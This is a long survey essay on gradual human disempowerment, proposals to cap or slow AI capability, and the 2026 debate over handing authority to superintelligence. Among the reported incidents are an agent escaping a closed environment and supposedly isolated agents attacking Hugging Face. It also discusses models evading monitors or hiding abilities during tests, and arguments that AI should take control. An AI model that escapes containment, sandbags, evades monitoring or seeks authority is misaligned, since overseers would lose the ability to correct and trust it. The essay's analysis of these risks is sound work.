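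The researcher Tom Davidson raises detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest it for them without becoming poorer relative to anyone else. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could also tax it at more than 50%. People who owned nearly everything would decide what got made, including culture.

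Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. But he sees no good reason for the leaders of the strongest states and AI companies to lose power too if their AI is aligned. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

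This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose power. But if only a few dozen owners could direct the world's AI, humanity as a whole would still have lost its dominance.

Ownership may also be less secure than it looks. It depends on a state to enforce it, and an owner who can't follow what a business does may have little say in how it is run. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The British monarch must still approve every Act of Parliament but hasn't refused since 1708, which shows how long a formal power can outlast the ability to use it. However, English kings knew they were losing power, and one was executed and another deposed, so this history is poor evidence that people would give up power quietly.

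Another objection is that aligned AI would warn people. Davidson points out that leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their choices would lead. Only a few leaders would need to coordinate, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand and respond to it.

Warnings help only people who want them and can act on them. Davidson himself sketches a scenario in which customers come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, and treat those who prefer truthful AI as a threat to their status. A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Kulveit and colleagues note that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could be the ones whose citizens had the least influence. An assistant aligned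 with a company may advise its directors to automate before their rivals do. Waiting also weakens people's leverage. The strike in the worked example loses more than nine-tenths of its relative force during the transition.

Past automation never removed human authority. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which calculation was needed, whereas AI may do both. This argument is convincing only if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything institutions need. As long as people do essential physical work or make judgments that AI can't, they keep some of their leverage.

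People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of power but none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, perhaps well before AI is capable enough to justify their fears. History supports this, and a society seems unlikely to lose power without serious opposition. But the opposition may fail, and Jedlička thinks the conflict itself could be among the most consequential disruptions.

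### How much are people delegating?

Much of the available evidence comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and it doesn't show a simple rise in delegation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in November 2025 people worked jointly with the model in 52% of conversations and handed over the task in 45%, a shift back towards collaboration. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the collaborative share had risen slightly again by February.

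People delegate more when they use agents. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product designed for agents, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of that difference came from people giving Claude more freedom on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

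Experience seems to make people check AI agents less. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of agents' requests for permission. New users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This could be the start of rubber-stamping. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing step-by-step approval with a more useful kind of supervision, watching for trouble and stepping in.

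In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, over a third of about 9,700 users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they were as likely as others to say they were learning more. But people are poor judges of whether their own skills are fading, and Anthropic acknowledges that the data can't rule out skill erosion. The sample was also unusual, since about 30% of respondents had computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

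Evidence about personal decisions is more worrying, though serious cases are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked Claude to write whole messages to romantic partners and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

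In conversations that users rated, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated the conversations with these problems higher than average, which fits Russell's worry that people will choose machines that are too helpful. But Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused the increase, which might reflect a change in who submits ratings. They also mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, and someone who takes bad advice can still stop following it later.

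None of these studies measures how much power people have lost. They count conversations, so one about a recipe counts as much as one about whether to close a factory, and they cover only one company's customers and older models. They also can't show whether people could take a task back. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, delegation is not disempowerment if people can still revise the arrangement or replace the system.

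Kulveit and colleagues propose more relevant measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do. A bank or ministry could also test itself by switching off its AI for a week to see whether its staff could still do the work.

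## Could people keep control by limiting how far AI exceeds them?

If control fails only when AI is far more capable than people, humanity might keep control by refusing to build AI that is so far ahead. A bank keeps the gap small on a lesser scale when its staff can still do the work with its AI off. In the chess example, a head start that was enough at a rating gap of 400 points wasn't enough at 800, but it would remain enough if the gap stayed at 400.

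Bostrom's "stunting" limits how far one machine exceeds people. Such a limit would have to cover every powerful machine, because a single developer who ignored it could defeat it. Some people would prohibit superintelligence altogether. Others propose slowing AI development, letting AI become more capable only as safeguards improve, building AI that gives advice but doesn't act, or making people themselves more capable.

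### Not building superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signers included Hinton and Russell. Russell described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures first, not a ban in the usual sense. But the prohibition could last a very long time, because researchers disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled at all.

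The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI through training instead of designing it, so they can't choose its goals precisely. Goals that look harmless in a weak system could lead a much stronger one to take over, and people would get no second attempt. They therefore think a careful company would be nearly as dangerous as a careless one.

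In a treaty proposal from the same year, MIRI researchers suggested that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing AI.

A halt would have a serious downside because it could delay cures for disease. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a halt can reply that narrower AI could still do much of this work and that people could build superintelligence later, whereas they couldn't undo a permanent loss of control.

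### OpenAI's moving ceiling

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it in this way. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

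They don't think alignment would be enough. Even if developers built a perfectly aligned AI, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Aguirre makes the same point with the story of the slow chief executive, but Bostrom thinks good goals could be enough.

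Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

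In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a closed environment, and Constantin reports that it lost ground to competitors as a result. But a company that sets its own limit can also raise it, and without a numerical limit nobody could show that the company had broken its promise.

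### Measuring AI by how well it predicts text

Altman and Brockman suggest that that number be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data.

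To calculate perplexity, developers give a model some text and record the probability it assigned to each word before seeing it. Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a lower perplexity of 2. Developers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one.

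Real models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on how a model divides up its text. If another model split the same three words into six tokens and still gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, or 2, so it would look much better without predicting any better. Developers could fix this by measuring prediction per character, but differences in training data would be harder to correct for.

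Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, describes these drawbacks.

One is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the losses alongside the scores:

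| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's published figures, though almost three years separate them. A ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress during that time.

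Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss could make models more dangerous than equally capable models trained without one.

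He would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This is close to Pachocki's position, which was to base limits on loss "and other measurements". Measuring evasion seems especially useful because evasion directly threatens control. But a model that was good at evading monitors might also hide that ability during a test, while faking a poor loss without its developers' help would be harder.

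A perplexity cap could slow AI progress even if it couldn't stop it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If companies' private models followed the same pattern, ten years of progress under a cap would take AI about as far as five years without one. Ivanov isn't sure that they would, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

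### Slowing down

Slower development can give supervision time to catch up, though it doesn't set a maximum gap. Suppose AI and its supervisors start out equal, AI improves by 100 rating points a year, supervisors improve by 40, and control fails once AI is 400 points ahead. People would lose control in under seven years. If AI improved by only 60 points a year, they would have 20 years. If it improved by 40 or less, the gap would never reach 400.

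In September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down, and in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait.

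He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026) gives its median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

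| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures for a 90-day wait are about 2 months and 5 months. The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The benefit of a waiting period is also limited because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's plan wouldn't gain the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September.

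Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop the car. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading the details.

Slowing AI development is more useful if people can learn along the way how capable AI can become before they lose control of it. A two-week wait might be enough for evaluators to find an obvious problem in a new model, and Lifland welcomes the experiment as practice for longer waits. But he doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

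### AI that advises but does not act

Another approach limits what AI does with its intelligence. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use several of those theories, rather than just one, to estimate the probability that a statement was true.

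Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to check what other AI systems plan to do. For example, it might assign 90% probability to a theory under which a plan has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to a theory under which the chance is 20%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If people had set the limit at 1%, Scientist AI would block the plan because of the second theory, even though it assigns that theory only 10% probability.

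An adviser like this would have no plan that a shutdown could interrupt, so it would avoid the problem of instrumental convergence. But people could easily turn it into an agent by asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and asking again. A company that let software do this automatically would save time and money. People might also come to follow advice they couldn't evaluate, and the decisions would then be theirs only in name. Bengio's best answer is that training would reward the adviser for accurate probabilities and not for what people did after hearing them, so it would have no reason to manipulate anyone. That makes the adviser safer to rely on, but doesn't stop anyone from building an agent instead.

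In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could instead get the benefits of superintelligence from many separate AI services, each with a limited task, time and budget. One service might design a bridge, another look for faults in the design and a third estimate the cost. No single system would need broad goals or long-term plans, and people would decide how to combine the results.

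Competition may again favor a single system, since a customer who wants a bridge would probably rather deal with one than coordinate fifty. Separate systems may also start working together, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Drexler's defenders could reply that those agents were largely copies of the same models with similar tasks. Services from different developers, with different training and no shared communication channel, would be less able to cooperate against people.

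### Making people more capable

People could also narrow the gap by increasing human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a halt to AI development would give people time to do this. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by up to about 11.5 points. But the child would need at least 20 years to become a researcher, and AI could change enormously in that time. Brain implants might be faster, though so far they have mainly helped people who have lost movement or speech.

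AI assistants already help people understand work they couldn't check alone, but people have to be able to trust the assistants. There is no sign that education or biology could make someone think 10,000 times faster, as a machine might. Greater human ability could therefore justify a somewhat higher limit on AI capability, but a limit would still be necessary.

### Would a limit hold?

Any limit requires a way to catch those who break it. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can detect more easily than a secret algorithm. Inspectors would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Amodei's evaluators could help, since people who work inside a company can see how it uses its computers.

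Inspectors wouldn't have to be perfect. If they had a 20% chance of noticing a secret project each month, they would catch a year-long project 93% of the time. But somebody must then act on what they find. Amodei compares outside evaluators to banking regulators. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to regulators because governments can impose serious penalties. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow. Karpf's criticism is a good argument for writing the limits into law, which Amodei also wants.

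Laws in one country wouldn't bind another. The United States and China might each fear that the other would cheat on a shared limit, but how they should respond depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it 20, sharing a limit 80, and losing control to AI 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and any race carries the same risk that everyone loses control.

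If that risk is 10%, a country that breaks the agreement while its rival complies can expect 90, compared with 80 if it also complies, so each will be tempted to cheat even if it trusts the other. If the risk is 50%, cheating on a compliant rival yields only 50, and a country does better to comply as long as it is more than 40% confident that its rival will too. At a risk of 30%, it needs to be about 74% confident. Evidence about the danger and better inspections can therefore both make an agreement possible, and each reduces the need for the other.

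Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed because China was determined to race, the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan partly addresses Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, because the pause would end if China refused to join. There has already been some cooperation, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

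Stolen and open models would be harder to deal with. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy, and thieves or hobbyists could train it beyond any limit. But a ceiling would also limit how capable a model they could start with. A criminal who copied the best permitted model would still need a lot of computing power to push it far beyond the ceiling. Ivanov's results suggest that further training can add a good deal of capability, though, so the ceiling would have to be low enough to leave a margin for those gains.

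Better algorithms would reduce that margin every year. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds annually, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years and 15 in eight, just under the size at which MIRI's proposed treaty would start monitoring clusters. Some limits may already be too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one that took more than that.

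Governments could lower the permitted amount of computing power as algorithms improved, or limit the abilities of the finished model instead. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to computing power as the measure for a limit because it captures gains in efficiency. MIRI would restrict the research, which would mean policing ideas as well as machines. Lifland's group favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Researchers usually have to test a new algorithm on many chips to know whether it works, so a cap could slow the discoveries that would make every other limit easier to break.

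## Should people keep control forever?

If a limit on AI's capability held, it would keep people in charge permanently, and not everyone wants that. Some people who work on AI safety think humanity should eventually give final authority to a superintelligence. Others dislike the idea but expect it to happen. In late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began arguing about it in public.

A handover is a deliberate, lasting transfer of final authority from people to AI. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea as plausible in October 2026 and distinguished it from successionism. As the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarises him, successionists think AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even if people suffer for it, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control might serve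 those interests best.

### The case for a wiser ruler

Supporters of giving AI control often start with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical, because people would die.

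Alexander describes five possible arrangements. Some, such as "Night Watchman" and "President Claude", have names that suggest limited roles, but he seems to prefer the one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, since the AI would work out what to do instead of taking orders. If it wanted what was good for people and knew much better how to achieve it, most human corrections would make things worse.

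That conclusion is reasonable if people can establish that the AI is aligned, but the comparison with cars gives little reason to think they can. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of cars can drive that far, but nobody can run a superintelligence as ruler of thousands of test worlds and count how many go wrong. People also agree about what a car journey is for, whereas much of politics is disagreement about aims.

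The philosopher David Estlund has a more basic objection to rule by experts. Someone may know better than everyone else what should be done and still have no right to be in charge. A doctor who knows what a patient should eat still has no right to force the patient to eat it. Supporters of handing control to AI can answer that one person's diet harms nobody else, while bad government can kill millions. That answer is more convincing if people value self-government only for its results.

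### Which people would be in control?

An obedient AI has to obey someone in particular. In the last part of his series on handover, Parekh lists five possibilities for who decides: one AI, a few labs, one government, two governments, or billions of people and AIs. The middle three would keep people in control but give most people no say.

One of the better arguments for handing control to AI is that it could protect against tyranny. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would no longer need soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. An AI with good values of its own could refuse, so someone who fears tyranny more than misaligned AI might prefer to be governed by such an AI.

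But a small group would probably also carry out the handover. Whoever trained the AI would choose its values, or the procedure it used to find them, and nobody could reverse that choice. A company that handed control of the world to an AI would have exercised more power than any dictator, even if it gave up that power immediately.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises a related plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Alexander calls it "plan C" and wants to keep it open as an option. Under this plan, the responsible AI companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin compares this with an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. He grants that Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but thinks the two are functionally almost the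 same, because in both a group that considers itself the good guys races to get power before the bad guys do.

Buterin also points out that AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent for this to matter. In the 19th century, countries outside Europe suffered when they faced industrialised opponents without having industrialised themselves. If AI brings a change on that scale, he thinks it natural to want all of humanity to share in it, rather than let a few people in one country decide who will be a second-class citizen.

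Altman and Brockman say that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. It probably does, as long as several companies remain close in capability. But competition also gives each company a reason to delegate more to its AI, so machines could still gradually come to rule even if no company dominates.

### Could permanent command be wrong?

If AI systems have interests, controlling them forever might wrong them. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm notes that Bostrom and Russell write as if more control were always better. Self-control is usually a virtue, but wanting complete control over another person is not. Nyholm argues that wanting complete control over robots becomes more troubling the more they resemble people, if only because of what the wish represents. If an AI were more like a part of its user, controlling it could count as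 self-control and be admirable.

This creates a dilemma for anyone building humanlike machines, because giving up control may be dangerous and keeping it may be wrong. Martin Vacek replied in 2023 that people need only "considerable" control, not complete control, and that such control over another person isn't always objectionable. Some relationships make one person responsible for what another does, or let one person act on another's behalf. Vacek thinks control over advanced robots could be justified in the same way, provided the robots also had considerable control over themselves.

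Vacek's reply works well for supervision but less well for permanent supervision. Parents, for example, have a good deal of control over their children, but they are supposed to give it up. If an AI had interests comparable to a person's and better judgment than a person, people would need a reason to supervise it forever. Safety might be a good enough reason while nobody could verify the AI's motives, but it would be a weaker one if they could.

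Nyholm's argument is partly about AI's resemblance to humans, so developers could avoid some of the problem by not making AI look or act human. But a machine that doesn't resemble a human might still be able to suffer, and nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a machine can.

Successionists take the moral argument much further. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes them as believing that AIs could become people's moral superiors, and that it would therefore be wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values. Torres objects that the label obscures a second group, who don't want AI to replace them but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds. If that group succeeded, whether humans were still in control would depend on whether its members still counted as human.

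Recognising an AI's interests doesn't require giving it power over everyone else. People already protect animals and children without letting them vote. Equal political rights would also be hard to arrange because software can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every mind had one vote, whoever made copies fastest could win any election.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *The problem of superintelligence: political, not technological* (2019) that people should try to establish a peaceful relationship with a superintelligence instead of trying to control it. He thinks the usual approach relies on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and that attempts at control might bring about the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

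He may be right that a superintelligence would treat people who tried to dominate it as a threat. But peace between states usually depends on what each can offer the other or do to it, and people might have little to offer a superintelligence and no way to harm it. If a political settlement is possible, the best time to make one is probably early, while AI still needs the chips and electricity that people supply. People would then have to find a way to make the terms hold after the AI no longer needed people.

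### Safe but powerless

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) is the best-known criticism of handover. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, describes talking to someone building AI at one of the big labs. He told her he saw no option after superintelligence except rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one was much better than everyone dying.

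Teslo objects mainly to the outcome in which everything goes well and people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such an arrangement. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would still be useful to each other once machines had permanently taken over their work.

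A supporter could reply that a benevolent AI would let people govern themselves if they wanted to. But that might not make them free. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. People who held elections with a superintelligence's permission would be in much the same position. Not everyone accepts this account of freedom, and someone facing famine or war might gladly give up Pettit's kind of freedom for safety.

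Teslo also asks how anyone could determine that the AI was benevolent in the first place. Even if it was benevolent at the handover, its values might drift as it learned, or have unexpected consequences centuries later, when people had no power to correct them. Human rulers may also become corrupt, but they eventually die, and rebels have sometimes overthrown them.

People who aren't yet born couldn't consent either. Later generations can usually repeal the laws and replace the governments they inherit, although every generation makes some decisions that can't be undone. A handover would take that ability away from all later generations, which makes it a form of lock-in. Supporters of a handover can answer that keeping human control also subjects future people to whatever disasters human governments cause.

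### The quarrel of November 2026

On 18 November, Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman thought giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". He said control could pass to AI by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people shouldn't accept handing society over to AI.

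Mills reported a week later that such remarks were aimed at Anthropic. People familiar with its internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy. In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

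Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he thinks neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to decide for themselves. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, a system he thinks may be efficient but isn't justified. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

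The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but some tasks are part of governing. Distributing a society's resources clearly is, unlike driving a car, and an autonomous weapon makes decisions that states have always reserved for people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

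Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them is presumably co-founder Tom Brown, who, according to Parekh, spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff". Williams adds that the view is mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence at Anthropic. He also says it is extremely unpopular with the public, which would give any executive a motive to deny holding it.

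Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches the opposite conclusion about Amodei. He finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls Mills's framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions. The quotations show that Amodei is willing to delegate some very important decisions, but not that he wants to make the delegation permanent. His colleagues' opinions are better evidence about the company than about him. The companies also had commercial reasons to quarrel. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before, and Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the original report largely meant OpenAI.

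Nobody has good figures for how many people favour a handover. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that some version of the view is held by 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs, and by a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is one newcomer's impression from conversations, and "some version" includes people who are resigned to a handover as well as those who would welcome it. Williams repeats the estimate as the share who support a handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus", but told Mills that people who expect it don't always think it is good. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, denies that there is such a consensus.

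### Is not building the only alternative?

Mowshowitz doesn't defend handover. He says most AI companies and their leaders know it is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer than talk about doing something democratic. He knows of only one plan that is less bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He says every other proposal he has seen either involves something worse or would soon fail.

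The instability comes from competition. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations that bet on AI have done best for decades and, whatever their original goals, end up giving more of themselves to AI. People who refused to hand over decisions could therefore lose influence to people who did, until they had none left.

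Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has one of the more detailed alternatives. He wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, while aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from gaining the ability to endanger the world. He says this won't work on the current path, and people will quickly lose control. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but takes the lack of a way to cap progress as confirmation that there is no plan.

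Mowshowitz is probably right that no existing plan is complete, but a complete plan may still be possible. His own alternative, refusing to build superintelligence, has a similar gap because it also requires a limit that everybody obeys. OpenAI proposes a middle course, a limit that rises with safeguards. If governments could enforce a ban, they could perhaps enforce a high limit too, although a ban is easier to check and leaves less room for mistakes about how much capability is safe.

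### Ways to give up less

People could delegate power and keep the right to take it back. A legislature might let an AI set interest rates for five years, after which the authority would return to human officials unless the legislature renewed it. The Roman republic appointed dictators for limited terms, usually no more than six months. The limit held for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. People would likewise rely on the AI's willingness to step down, and they would have to keep enough trained staff to do the job again.

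People could also delay handing over control to AI. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then spends as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. People would also consider during that time whether to hand over control.

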